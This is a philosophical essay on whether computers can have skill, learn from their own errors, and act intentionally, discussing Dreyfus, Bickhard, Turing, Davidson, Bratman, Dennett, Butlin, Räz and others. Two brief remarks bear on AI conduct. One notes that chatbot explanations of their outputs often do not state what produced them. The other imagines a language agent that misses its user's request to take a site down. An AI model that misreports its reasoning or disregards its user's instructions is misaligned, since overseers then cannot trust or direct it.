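Dreyfus came to accept that a computational system can draw on past experience without looking up a rule or retrieving a memory. A trained neural network responds to a new input much as it learned to respond to similar ones. Dreyfus says that such networks share important structural features of the intentional arc, because their past has changed how they respond to the present. He also compares the state a network is in when an input arrives with the expectations an expert brings to a situation.

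This removes the third premise of Dreyfus's argument. The computer running the network does follow instructions, but they are for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them are about wet roads or grieving jockeys. Training has already determined how much each part of the input affects the output, so the network doesn't have to search a list of facts for the relevant ones, and the regress never starts. Some of his evidence is also out of date. In 1972 he thought further progress towards machines that transcribe speech was unlikely, but ordinary phones now do this.

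The second premise, that skill is more than a stock of facts and rules, may still be true. If so, it helps explain why learned networks succeeded where hand-written programs struggled, but it is no longer a reason to think that computers can't have skill.

Dreyfus had a further objection, which also applies to networks. Any two things are similar in countless ways, so a network can learn the wrong similarity from its examples. A network that learns when to brake from scenes in which every pedestrian is on a marked crossing may fail to brake for someone who steps out between parked cars. Its designers will say that it failed to generalise, but one could equally say that it had been responding to crossings all along.

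Dreyfus thought that people avoid this because they have similar bodies. Their brains group some inputs together from the start, and their bodies affect what they meet first and most often, such as things within reach. They also find similar things satisfying, so they learn to group together situations in which the same action satisfies them. A network with no body and no feelings about its failures would be very unlikely to learn the same similarities, and he expected it to look "hopelessly stupid" to us.

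This now looks too strong as a prediction about what a network without a body could learn. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people write about the similarities that matter to them, so a model can pick up many human ways of sorting things without having the bodies that produced them. How far this amounts to a grasp of its surroundings is a separate, partly empirical question.

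A network may still misjudge what is relevant even if there is no regress. A language agent repairing a website, for example, may respond sensibly to each error message but miss its user's request to take the site down. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the Predictive Mind*, argues that the frame problem also threatens predictive processing, the theory that the mind works by predicting its inputs and correcting the errors. He thinks some of the difficulties may even be worse for this theory.

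### Completing a task and knowing when to stop

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, develop the idea that intelligent action depends on what matters, without relying on claims about how computers work. They distinguish two ways of acting intelligently. Efficient task-completion means doing well at a narrowly defined activity, judged apart from everything else going on. Intelligent engagement in an activity means deciding well when, where, how and why to do it, given the situation and the other things one could be doing.

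Their example is a man who makes an excellent omelette while his house burns down around him. He completes the task but acts very foolishly. They say much the same of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human. It would keep playing superbly while the building that housed its computers burned, even if the fire were easy to put out.

AI researchers often describe common sense as knowledge of how the world works, an everyday physics and psychology. Hasselberger and Lott think this leaves something out. The man with the omelette might be able to predict exactly how the fire will spread, but he misjudges how much the omelette matters. Someone who sells her wedding ring to buy eggs has chosen a means that works but is, in ordinary circumstances, foolish. A person who wants to host a good party has to decide what would make it good before she can look for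 ways to bring that about.

Hasselberger and Lott add that people are always engaged in more than their present task. A guest at a dinner can truthfully say "I'm teaching kindergarten" with no children in the room, because teaching is one of the continuing activities that make up her life. Whether it makes sense to do something now depends partly on how it fits with such activities. For reasons like these, they conclude that common sense involves judgment about how to act and live well, and that wisdom is the same ability in its perfected form.

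Hasselberger and Lott give a convincing account of what it takes to act sensibly, but an agent can act intentionally without acting sensibly. The man in the burning house is making an omelette on purpose, and he could tell us so. A sceptic might say that an agent must have the capacity for such judgment, even if it doesn't always use it. The man could have put down the pan, whereas AlphaZero can only play. But if the capacity includes a view of one's life as a whole, the requirement would exclude infants and dogs, which seem to do some things on purpose.

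A weaker requirement, that some things must matter more to an agent than others, is more plausible. Hasselberger and Lott point out that a car that beeps when a passenger isn't wearing a seatbelt operates in accordance with the value of safety without valuing anyone's safety. A chatbot that tells someone to leave the omelette and get out of the house gives good advice, but it too might not value anyone's safety.

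### Whether it takes a body

Hasselberger and Lott's argument does not depend on what a machine is made of or on its internal processes, and they take no position on whether a machine could have human-level intelligence. Dreyfus thought a body was necessary, but in *What Computers Can't Do* he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with one, provided that its parts were enough like a human being's. He doubted only that a digital computer could control it.

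A critic can ask how much skill depends on having a body. In Dreyfus's account, a learner driver improves by trying things and finding out what happens. A body in traffic makes this possible, but so would any environment that responds to the learner's actions. A program can learn in a simulated car, and a language agent that runs a faulty command gets an error message. Some of Dreyfus's own examples support this objection, since a chess grandmaster needs very little bodily skill to find a good move.

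The sociologist Harry Collins has made a related objection since his review of Dreyfus, *Embedded or embodied?* (1996). According to Guo, in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, Collins holds that the core of human cognition is taking part in social practices rather than having a biological body. The case of the bettor gives this some support, because he has to know what a race is and what a death in the family does to people, and he could have learned much of this through talk. If Collins is right, machines would have to take part in social life to be agents, but having no arms or legs would not in itself rule them out.

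Dreyfus's point about needs is harder to answer. A system can receive feedback from its environment without that feedback mattering to it. When researchers train a network by reinforcement learning, they decide what counts as success, whereas Dreyfus thinks an agent's success in the world depends on whether the agent is satisfied. Giving the network a body would not be enough to change this. A car has a body and needs petrol, but running out is a problem only for the driver. It is also unclear whether a body is necessary, because neither Dreyfus nor his critics have shown that only living bodies can have needs of the relevant kind.

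Dreyfus's remaining requirement is therefore that things go well or badly for the system itself. Mark Bickhard's theory of representation has a similar requirement, that a system be able to detect its own errors. A system could meet Bickhard's requirement without meeting Dreyfus's, since a self-driving car could detect every skid and correct its steering without being emotionally shaken by any of them. Dreyfus thought that a human learner who was never shaken would not become an expert, but it doesn't follow that the car couldn't become one.

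## The case that computational models cannot explain learning from error

A third argument against computational agency is that a computer cannot learn from its errors because it has none of its own. On this view, a self-driving car that corrects a skid has not registered that something went wrong, even though it seems to have. The skid is an error to the engineers, who wanted the car to stay on the road, while the car just responds to its sensors in the way they arranged.

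### Trials, errors and failures

The phrase "trial and error" blurs the distinctions between trying, making an error and failing, which can occur separately. Suppose a woman gets home in the dark with a bunch of similar keys. She tries the brass key in the front door, thinking it is the right one, but it won't turn. Putting the key in the lock is a trial because she is attempting to open the door. She has made an error because she was wrong about which door the key was for. She has also failed because she wanted to get inside and hasn't. If she had tried the right key, knowing that the lock often jams, she could have failed without making an error. If the door had been unlocked and had swung open when she leaned on it, she would still have made the error but would not have failed.

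A machine in a lock factory might push keys into locks all day and stamp the ones that don't turn. It isn't trying to open the locks, so it hasn't failed when a key doesn't turn. If a worn sensor leads it to stamp a good key, an inspector will call that an error, but the machine treats the good key exactly as it treats the bad ones. The objection is that all computers are like this machine, in that their designers judge some of their outputs wrong, but the computers themselves have no aims and so get nothing wrong.

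The charge is relevant to agency because someone who acts intentionally can fail at what she is doing and can usually find out that she has failed, as when she presses the wrong button. Mark Bickhard, who works in both philosophy and psychology, has developed the part of the charge that concerns error.

### The dagger and the pellet

Jerry Fodor compared Macbeth with a frog that snaps at a small pellet as if it were a fly. Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, tries to take hold of it and fails, and begins to suspect that it is only in his mind. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, quote Fodor's remark that he and Macbeth both make mistakes but are "in a position to recover". The frog cannot recover because it cannot tell flies from pellets.

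A biologist watching the frog can say that it has made an error, but the frog cannot use that judgment. Bickhard calls an error that the system itself can register and use a "system-detectable" error. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that Fodor did not take the idea much further, whereas Bickhard made it a test that every theory of representation has to pass. The test requires only that the error change something inside the system that can affect what it does next, even if the system is not conscious of the error.

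### Why nobody can check an encoding from the inside

Bickhard argues against the view that a representation stands for something by corresponding to it, as three dots stand for the letter S in Morse code. He calls such representations encodings. On this view, a frog's brain represents a fly by going into a state that flies reliably cause.

Bickhard accepts that encodings exist, but he thinks they represent things only to someone who already understands what they stand for. In Morse code, three dots stand for S only to people who know the dots, the letter and the rule that links them. Bickhard makes the same point in *Interactivism* about a correspondence that nobody invented. Physicists count neutrinos in a mine to learn about fusion in the sun, but they can do this only because they can already think about neutrinos, fusion and the connection between them.

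Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, and in work with the psychologist Robert Campbell (a different Campbell from the one who writes about practical knowledge), argues roughly as follows:

1. To learn from its errors, a system must be able to detect them itself.
2. The only way to find out whether an encoding is wrong is to compare it with what it represents.
3. A system has no access to what an encoding represents except through that same encoding.
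4. So a system that represents things only by encoding them cannot detect its errors.
5. So it cannot learn from them, and its apparent learning is something that its designers built in.

Bickhard and Campbell (1996), in *Topologies of Learning and Development*, defend the first premise in steps. Learning requires a change in the system. Changing a system that is doing well risks spoiling what works, so the change should come after an error. An error that only an onlooker knows about cannot set off a change in the system, so the system has to detect it. The second step is too strong, because people also learn from success. If the first key the woman tries opens the door, she learns which key it is. But she learns this only because the key might not have turned and she would have noticed. The premise is safe if it requires only that a learner be able to detect errors, whether or not she has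 made one.

They add that a system must produce some output before it can be in error. A system that only takes in and sorts inputs cannot tell an input that signals an error from one that just needs sorting. Even a pain signal would not help it, because nothing it did could have caused the pain.

An example illustrates the second and third premises. Suppose a system goes into a certain state when it detects a cow, and a horse on a dark night puts it into the same state. To discover the error, the system would have to compare its cow state with the animal in front of it. But its only information about the animal is that the cow state is on.

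Philosophers have tried to explain why the state is mistaken. Fodor's explanation is that horses would not trigger it if cows didn't, whereas cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Ruth Millikan appeals to the evolutionary history of such states, and Fred Dretske to what the animal has learned. Bickhard objects that these theories would at best allow an observer to call the state mistaken. A frog, for example, does not know its ancestors' history and so cannot use it to find out what its fly detector is for. The objection is a little unfair, because these philosophers were asking what makes a representation false, not how its owner could find out. People can have false beliefs without ever discovering that they are false. But anyone who wants to explain learning from error does have to explain how the learner could discover its own mistakes.

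The third premise is easier to doubt. If a robot's camera shows a clear corridor and the robot runs into a glass door, its bumper gives it information about the corridor that the camera did not. Bickhard would reply that the bumper reading is another encoding, so the robot is only checking its representations against each other. It can detect that they conflict, but it can't tell from the conflict alone which of them is wrong. However, people who walk into glass doors are in much the same position, and they learn from it. Bielecka and Miłkowski, who defend a computational view of the mind, accept that learning from mistakes requires a capacity to get things wrong. They think a system can monitor the accuracy of its model by checking it against several sources of feedback. Bickhard could answer that the robot found the door by driving into it, which fits his theory better than the one he attacks.

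Bickhard and Campbell allow that a system with no outputs can change, for example by picking up statistical patterns in its inputs. When they say that its apparent learning was "designed in", they mean that everything that makes it change in one way rather than another was there before the first input arrived, and that the system cannot alter this. But a baby's brain also has ways of changing before the baby has learned anything, so a built-in procedure alone cannot disqualify the machine. The objection has to be that the machine, unlike the child, never gets better at learning.

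### Turning the sceptic's argument round

The middle part of Bickhard's argument is an old argument for scepticism about knowledge. The sceptic says that I can never tell whether my perceptions are accurate, because to check them I would have to step outside them and compare them with the world. Most philosophers reject this conclusion but disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

Bickhard thinks the reasoning is correct if all representations are encodings. But people and animals plainly learn from their errors, so they must be able to detect them, and their representations cannot all be encodings. *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents* says that if the sceptic's argument were correct, no system of any kind could correct itself, which would destroy artificial intelligence and cognitive science.

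Used in this way, the argument applies to all systems, since Bickhard says that no system, "animal or machine", can compare an encoding with what it is supposed to represent. Using it against computers in particular requires the further premise that computers can represent things only by encoding them. The fact that programmers choose symbols to stand for customers, prices and so on does not establish this premise, because it leaves open what else the system can do with those symbols.

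### Why learning has to start with guesses

On the encoding view, the world puts knowledge into the mind, much as a signet ring leaves its shape in wax. Bickhard points out in *Learning is Scaffolded Construction* that the ideal way to learn would then be to receive a single clear impression and make no errors, since errors would contribute nothing.

Bickhard and Campbell think that learners have to construct what they know, because knowing how to deal with something is a way of being organised, and the world cannot impose that organisation on them. A child cannot tell from a picture of one chair what else counts as a chair. Some of what learners construct will be wrong, so they have to try it out, keep what works and discard what doesn't. This process of variation and selection resembles evolution.

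When a learner has nothing to guide her, her variations must also be blind. If she already knew which of them would succeed, she would already have the knowledge that her learning is supposed to explain. The woman on the step does have some guidance. She skips the tiny key that obviously belongs to a padlock because she has learned about keys before. Bickhard and Campbell accept that most learning is guided in this way, but they hold that the guidance comes from earlier trials, by the learner or in the evolution of her species, and that the first of these trials must have been blind.

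This is a plausible account of where knowledge ultimately comes from, but it does little to distinguish people from machines, since a computer can easily generate random variations and keep the ones that pass a test. A sceptic about machines would have to object that passing the test is a success only for whoever wrote it.

### Representation as an indication of what is possible

Bickhard's alternative starts from the problem of choosing what to do. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue and eat. If a hawk's shadow passes over, the frog can also jump into the water. To choose between these actions, it needs something in its brain to indicate that both are possible and what each will lead to. Bickhard thinks such indications are the most basic kind of representation.

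He explains how they could work without assuming representation. Suppose a robot has one routine for going through doorways and another for turning round. When its sensors are in a certain state, the program sets up a pointer to the doorway routine. A pointer is a record of where something is stored in the machine. A second pointer picks out the internal state that the routine should end in. If the robot runs the routine, it either reaches that state or it doesn't, and the program can use the result to select what happens next.

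This avoids the sceptic's problem because the robot does not have to compare a representation with the world. It compares the internal state its program indicated it would reach with the state it is actually in, and it has access to both. The world affects the result because what is in front of the robot partly determines whether it reaches the indicated state. The robot in effect takes the doorway to be wide enough and free of glass when it indicates that it can go through, although it stores no statement about width or glass. Bickhard writes in *Robots and Representations*, "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned."

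Macbeth fits this account well. Seeing a dagger indicates to him that he can grasp it, and he discovers his error when his hand closes on nothing. The frog is a harder case. According to Bickhard, it represents the possibility of flicking its tongue and eating, rather than flies as such. If swallowing a pellet leaves the frog in the same state as swallowing a fly, nothing has gone wrong from its point of view. If the pellet leaves it in a different state, the frog could detect that eating had not gone as indicated, but it could never find out that what it swallowed was not a fly.

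People represent more than the next thing they can do, so Bickhard has to explain how they think about objects. His example is a child's toy block. The child can look at it, turn it over, drop it or chew it, and after doing any of these things she can still do the others. All this remains possible if she puts the block in the toy box and comes back later, but not if someone burns it. Bickhard suggests that, for an infant, a block is this stable set of possibilities. He draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget and admits that the account is only an outline.

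One difficulty is that even very simple systems now seem capable of system-detectable error. A web browser requests a page, and its program specifies what to do when the page arrives. If nothing comes back within thirty seconds, the program registers this and tries again. The browser seems to meet Bickhard's test, yet few people would say it was wrong about anything. Either very simple machines can make errors of their own, or such errors require more than a mismatch between an indicated state and an actual one.

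### What Bickhard rules out

Bickhard criticizes computational models, but he does not think artificial agents are impossible. In *Robots and Representations*, he argues that moderately complex robots naturally have representations that can be true or false for the robots themselves. He thinks this opens the way to "genuine higher cognition for artificial agents". In *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, he says that natural and artificial agents equally face the problem of choosing what to do next.

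He rejects the theory that representations are encodings, and with it the idea that a system could represent the world just by processing inputs. He applies this objection to neural networks as well as to symbols. A network trained to recognise flies has learned to sort inputs, which is useful for setting up indications of what is possible, but in his view its output does not represent a fly.

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) give an example similar to that of the network that learned to respond to crossings rather than pedestrians. A network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old may have learned only to detect wrinkles, in which case it made no error by the standard of what it learned.

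They go on to simulate a small neural circuit that can register this kind of mistake. The circuit links a unit that stands for salt to looking white and tasting salty, and white grains are enough to activate that unit. If the circuit then receives the input for tasting but not the one for saltiness, an error unit becomes active and suppresses the salt unit. Another kind of error unit responds to things that should not be there. Because the simulation runs on an ordinary computer, it is good evidence that a computational system can detect a conflict between what it has inferred and what it receives. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the researchers specified the features of salt in advance. They suggest that the error signals could guide learning, but the circuit they describe only revises its classification of the grains. It also doesn't taste the grains itself, so it falls short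 of the interaction that Bickhard requires.

In a 2015 interview, Bickhard took a harder line on machines, saying that interactions have to be able to succeed or fail and that "computers simply aren't normative" (Faggella, 2015, *Dr. Mark Bickhard*). He meant that nothing is correct or incorrect for a computer. He contrasted a rock, which can sit undisturbed for billions of years, with a candle flame, which goes out when it runs out of wax or oxygen. The flame helps to keep itself going because its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air. A bacterium can also detect when swimming is no longer helping it, since it swims while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated and tumbles when the concentration falls. In Bickhard's view, almost every part of a robot is like the rock. According to an account of the interview published by Emerj, he acknowledged that some robots can detect a low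 battery and plug themselves in, but thought this did not make them different enough from the rock.

This seems to contradict *Robots and Representations*, in which a few pointers were enough for representation. But *Interaction and Representation* helps to reconcile the two. In it, Bickhard says that a process has a function for a system if it contributes to the system's continued existence, and that representation is one such function. So a robot's pointers would count as representations for the robot only if they helped to keep it going. Even in 2015 he did not rule out artificial agents. He said that future robots might have a stake in the world, and it would then matter to them whether they were right about what they could do.

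Susser (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Body*, reads Bickhard in this constructive way. Dreyfus described what human skill requires of a human body, and Susser thinks Bickhard describes what any physical system would need to be intelligent. He recommends building simple systems that need to be intelligent to keep functioning.

Requiring self-maintenance would explain why the browser's timeout does not seem to be the browser's own error, but it is less clear that this is the right requirement. A hunger striker who gives in and eats has failed by her own standard, although eating keeps her alive. Bickhard could say that such aims grow out of simpler ones that do serve survival. But he would then be granting that a creature's aims can diverge from what keeps it alive, and he would need a further argument to show that they must have begun by serving survival.

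### Turing's two kinds of error

The oldest reply to this family of objections comes from Turing (1950), who thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which have no faults by definition and so can never make mistakes in this sense. An error of conclusion happens when a machine's output means something false. A machine could make one by printing "0 = 1" over and over. It could also generalize from its observations using a method that is bound to go wrong occasionally. If it had observed only white swans, it might print that all swans are white.

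The swan program runs perfectly and still reaches a false conclusion, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks a computer cannot be wrong because it always does what its program specifies. The error does not show that the programmer was careless, since any method of generalising from experience will sometimes mislead.

Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion does not answer Bickhard. Turing says that errors of conclusion can arise only when "some meaning is attached" to the machine's output. If the people who read the printout supply the meaning, then the error exists for them and not for the machine. The stamp on the good key in the lock factory is an error of this kind. Turing's categories also leave out mistakes in performance. An error of functioning departs from a design and an error of conclusion departs from the facts, but a mistake in performance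 departs from what the agent herself meant to do.

Turing came closer to meeting Bickhard's demand when he predicted that machines would observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". A machine that did this would be using its errors to change its program, but Turing did not say whose purpose the changes would serve.

Turing quotes a lecture in which Professor Jefferson complained that no mechanism could "be made miserable by its mistakes". Turing suspected that many claims about what machines can't do were disguised arguments about consciousness. That seems true of Jefferson's complaint but not of Bickhard's argument, since a system can use an error without feeling anything about it.

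### Whose standard it is

Suppose a delivery robot meets the requirements Bickhard set in *Robots and Representations*. Its program indicates that it can get through a doorway, but its wheels stall, and from then on it takes another route. A sceptic can still object that the robot is detecting errors for its designers, by a standard they chose. They decided that stalled wheels count as an error and that delivering the parcel counts as success, just as researchers choose the reward in reinforcement learning.

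Bickhard and Campbell accept that a system that learns only by criteria someone designed in advance can learn no further than those criteria allow. But they also argue that errors don't have to be labeled, because any input a system is not set up to handle can serve as an error signal. In a simple machine, getting stuck in an endless loop might be enough. The designers would not have to foresee each error, but they would still have decided that getting stuck is a reason to change.

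If the objection depends only on where the standard came from, it would apply to people too. Evolution gave people pain, a built-in error signal, and they get many of their other standards from parents and teachers. A pupil learning French gets her standard of pronunciation from her teacher, but she still makes her own mistake when she mispronounces a word.

A stronger sceptical argument is that the pupil has made the standard her own, whereas the robot has not. If engineers reversed the robot's settings so that stalled wheels counted as success, it would steer towards walls as efficiently as it had avoided them. A drastic enough operation on the pupil's brain might have a similar effect on her. But a teacher who told her to start mispronouncing everything would have to give her a reason, because she wants people in France to understand her.

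## The case that a computational system can act intentionally

On Davidson's causal theory of action, an action is intentional if a suitable desire and belief cause it in the right way. For example, a pupil practises her French vowels intentionally if her desire to be understood in France and her belief that practising will help cause her to practise in the right way. The theory sets no condition about consciousness, a living body or thoughts about oneself, which is why Berkich could use it against Baker's claim that agents need a first-person perspective. On this theory, a computer can act intentionally if it can have desires and beliefs that cause its actions in the right way.

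### Causes of the right kind

Davidson called the wanting a "pro-attitude", a term wide enough to cover a passing whim as well as a sense of duty. His theory says, roughly, that someone does something intentionally if:

1. She has a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind.
2. She believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind.
3. The pro-attitude and the belief cause her to do it.
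4. They cause it in the right way.

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) presents the same idea as a practical syllogism, in which someone desires an end, sees that an action is a means to it, and so takes the action.

The fourth condition is needed because a person's desire and belief can cause what the person wants without the person doing it on purpose. Davidson's example, from 1973, is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call such causes deviant, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what the right kind of cause would be.

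A common suggestion is that the attitudes must guide the movement as well as set it off. A climber who was letting go of the rope on purpose would have opened his hand further if the rope had snagged, whereas the nervous climber's trembling would not have adjusted.

A machine's movements can have deviant causes too. Suppose a robot arm is holding a box, and its program calculates that dropping the box would meet its goal of reducing the load. The calculation overheats the processor, the power cuts out and the gripper opens. The goal and the calculation caused the box to fall, but they did not guide the gripper. In the normal case, the program sends a command to open the gripper, checks whether the box has dropped, and opens the gripper wider if the box is stuck. So a machine can meet the guidance requirement, and an engineer can check whether it has by tracing the route from the calculation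 to the motor, which nobody can yet do in much detail for a person.

It is harder to show that a machine meets the first two conditions. A number in the robot's memory might guide the gripper perfectly without being a desire, and Searle would say the number is about the load only because the engineers use it that way. The causal theory describes what desires and beliefs must do but does not explain what makes a state a desire or a belief.

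Some philosophers object that the causal theory leaves out the agent, because when we look closely at an action, we find only a cluster of causes and effects. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* sidesteps this "disappearing agent" objection by arguing that ethics needs only a clear criterion for telling action from mere behaviour. The objection applies equally to human and machine actions. But if it is sound, showing that a machine satisfies the causal theory is not enough to show that it acts.

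### Intentions as commitments

A desire and a belief may explain why someone opens an umbrella, but Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that making plans also requires intentions, which differ from desires because they commit us. I can want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to spend it at my desk, but I can't sensibly intend to do both.

Computer scientists used Bratman's theory to design programs. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who were among the first to do so, took three claims about intention from it. An agent that intends to do something has to work out how to do it, rules out new plans that conflict with it, and tracks whether its attempts are succeeding, trying again if they fail. Programs built on these lines are called belief-desire-intention systems. They keep separate records of how things are, what would be desirable and what they are committed to doing.

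Suppose a hospital robot of this kind is committed to delivering blood samples to the laboratory by noon, and its plan is to take the east corridor. At 11.40 its camera shows a row of beds across the corridor. One cycle of the program might then run as follows:

1. The robot updates its beliefs to include the fact that the beds are blocking the corridor.
2. It checks its commitments against its beliefs. The planned route will not work, but the laboratory is still open and there may be other ways to reach it. The robot drops the route and keeps the intention to deliver the samples.
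3. It looks for other means, and finds that it could wait, take the west corridor or cross the courtyard.
4. It filters these options. It also intends to keep enough charge to get back to its dock, which rules out the long way round by the courtyard. A request to collect some linen arrives at this point, and the robot rejects it because the detour would make the samples late.
5. It chooses the west corridor because it cannot tell how long the beds will be there. It sets off and starts checking its progress along the new route.

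The robot decided by its existing commitment, without comparing the value of clean linen with the value of the samples. Intentions are useful to an agent with little time to think because they let it act without such comparisons. The robot would drop the commitment if it learned that the doctor had cancelled the test. Designers have to decide how often the program should reconsider. Reconsidering at every step might keep the robot from ever arriving, but if it never reconsidered, it might wait all night outside a closed laboratory.

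The robot's program contains a list called "intentions", but that name doesn't show that the robot has any. The robot would still deliver the samples if a programmer renamed the list, because what the list does in the program doesn't depend on its name. If having an intention means having a state that gives the agent problems to solve, filters its options and keeps it trying, the robot has one. A sceptic has to say what else a human intention involves. One answer is that the doctor who ordered the test cares whether the samples arrive, and the robot doesn't.

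### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett offered a way to decide whether a system has beliefs and desires without first finding them inside it. We can predict what something will do from the laws of physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We can also adopt what he called the intentional stance, which means working out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its calculations, but she can expect it to take a queen she has left undefended.

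In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) reports Dennett's view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. Many computer programs would qualify.

An obvious objection is that this counts too many things as agents. Dennett noted that we could describe a lectern as wanting to stay at the centre of the world and believing that it is already there. He answered that this description doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't predict without it. A thermostat is a harder case, because we can predict when the heating will come on by supposing that the thermostat wants the room to be at twenty degrees and believes that it is colder. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case of agency, and denied that there was a sharp line between thermostats and people.

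A more serious version of the objection uses a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981. The machine stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length, and all it does is look up what to say next. The table would be far too large to build, but we could predict the machine's replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker. If the machine does not mean anything by what it says, then being predictable from the intentional stance isn't enough to make something an intentional agent.

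To avoid this kind of problem, List changes Dennett's account. He treats the success of an intentional explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, rather than as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but losing the licence would not take away the ability. On this view, agency is a real feature of the system, and an observer could be wrong about it.

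He also answers the objection that an AI system is only executing an algorithm. A person is also a biophysical system, and a true description of the neurons firing in a voter's brain does not show that she voted for no reason. That description and one that mentions her reasons can both be correct, and the one that mentions her reasons may explain more.

List gives a more exact test when he discusses control over one's actions, which he considers necessary for free will. Suppose I raise my arm in a committee meeting to vote "yes". My intention made the difference if I would not have raised my arm without it, and would still have raised it in similar circumstances with the same intention. The exact state of my neurons is too specific to pass this test, because I would have voted the same way if a few of them had fired differently. For an AI system, we can ask whether its actions vary systematically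 with its representations and goals, or only with details of the underlying computation.

Block's machine seems to fail this test. Each of its replies depends on a separate entry in the table, so we could not alter everything it says about, for example, tomorrow's weather by changing a single state. List's version therefore sets a stricter standard for agency than Dennett's. It still relies on judgments about which explanation is best, and it does not clearly exclude the thermostat, whose setting makes a systematic difference to what it does. List accepts that agency can be rich or narrow, so he could allow the thermostat a very narrow kind.

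### Learning what actions lead to

Dennett's approach is behavioural in Wong's sense. Wong classes Anscombe and Davidson as architectural, along with others who look for an agent's inner organisation, because both require agents to have a capacity for reason. He also mentions a notion of primitive action that does not require this capacity, so agents much simpler than people could act in this sense. In several recent accounts, researchers look for this kind of agency in systems that learn.

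Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, people label examples and training brings the system's outputs closer to the labels. In reinforcement learning, training depends on the rewards that follow what the system does. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency on criteria Butlin takes from Dretske. Butlin distinguishes between them because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they help to bring about.

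A network that labels photographs of junctions "left" or "right" may give the same answers as one that has learned to steer a car to a destination. The first network's label is right or wrong as soon as the network produces it. The second network turns left because turning left at similar junctions has tended to get the car to its destination.

This is only a minimal kind of agency. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that some of these systems are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. They are the ones that search forward, trying out actions in a model of their environment before taking one.

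Suppose two robots have learned to find a charger at the end of the left-hand passage. The first has learned only that turning left is rewarded, while the second has a map. If someone moves the charger to the right-hand passage and tells both robots, the first cannot use the information and will keep turning left until repeated failures change its behavior. The second updates its map, works out where each turn would lead, and turns right. Saying that the second robot turned right because the charger was there describes a step in its computation and is not just a convenient way of predicting its behavior.

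The second robot comes close to meeting Davidson's conditions. One of its states represents where each turn leads, another ranks the outcomes, and together they produce the turn. Anscombe would also require the robot to know what it is doing. But if engineers programmed it to answer "Why?" by reporting the result of its search, the answer would state what actually led to the turn. When a chatbot explains its own output, there is often no assurance that the explanation states what actually produced it.

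### Owning the mechanism

People often object that whatever a machine does is the work of its designers. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, accepts that this is true of some machines and proposes a way to tell which. An agent has to control what it does, and he thinks it can do so only if the mechanism that leads to the action is its own, meaning that the agent has learned it.

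He illustrates this with a very simple program called a projective simulation model. It defends a row of doors against an attacker, who shows an arrow before moving one door to the left or right. The program has to move the same way to block the attack, but it starts with no information about what the arrows mean.

The program links each arrow to each of the two possible moves, and every link starts with a weight of 1. The chance of a move is the weight of its link divided by the total weight of both links from that arrow, so each move starts with a chance of one half. In the simplest version, every successful block adds 1 to the weight of the link the program used. After one success, the chance of making the same move in response to that arrow is two thirds, and after eight it is nine tenths.

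Räz does not count the program's first moves as actions, because they result entirely from the designers' choices and a random number. After training, the program's weights reflect what happened when it tried one move or the other, rather than being random or set by the designers. Räz suggests that we can regard these weights as the program's own very simple "reasons".

Räz compares this program with two others. A hard-wired program makes the right move every time from the start, but it does not own its mechanism because its designers put the answer in. A program that always chooses at random doesn't own its mechanism either, and neither program could come to own one because neither can learn. He also describes a version of the game in which the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. A learning program that gradually forgets its old associations recovers, but the hard-wired program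 would be wrong every time from then on.

The proposal explains why it can seem right to give the designers credit for what a payroll program does, but not for every move of a program that taught itself chess. It also has an odd consequence. Suppose we copy the weights from a trained program into a new one and stop the new one from learning. The two will behave the same way as long as the arrows keep their meaning, and nobody chose the weights in either. But the copy has never learned anything, so if ownership depends on a system's own history, only the original acts. This matters in practice for language models, because companies train a model once and then run many copies of it.

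Räz accepts that his program is too simple to be a full agent, and that its designers still chose its structure and learning rule. He also says that it contains no representation of reasons or intentions. He has in mind a thin kind of agency, the sort we might attribute to a cat. So his account supports the claim that a machine's behaviour can be its own, but it does not by itself show that a machine can act for a reason.

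### Seven capacities and a need for coherence

It may be better to ask how much agency a system has, and of what kind, than whether it has any. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, which they updated in July 2026, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours available to it.
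2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals or values, and using internal resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: detecting when outcomes differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
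7. Autonomy: using the other six more or less without outside control.

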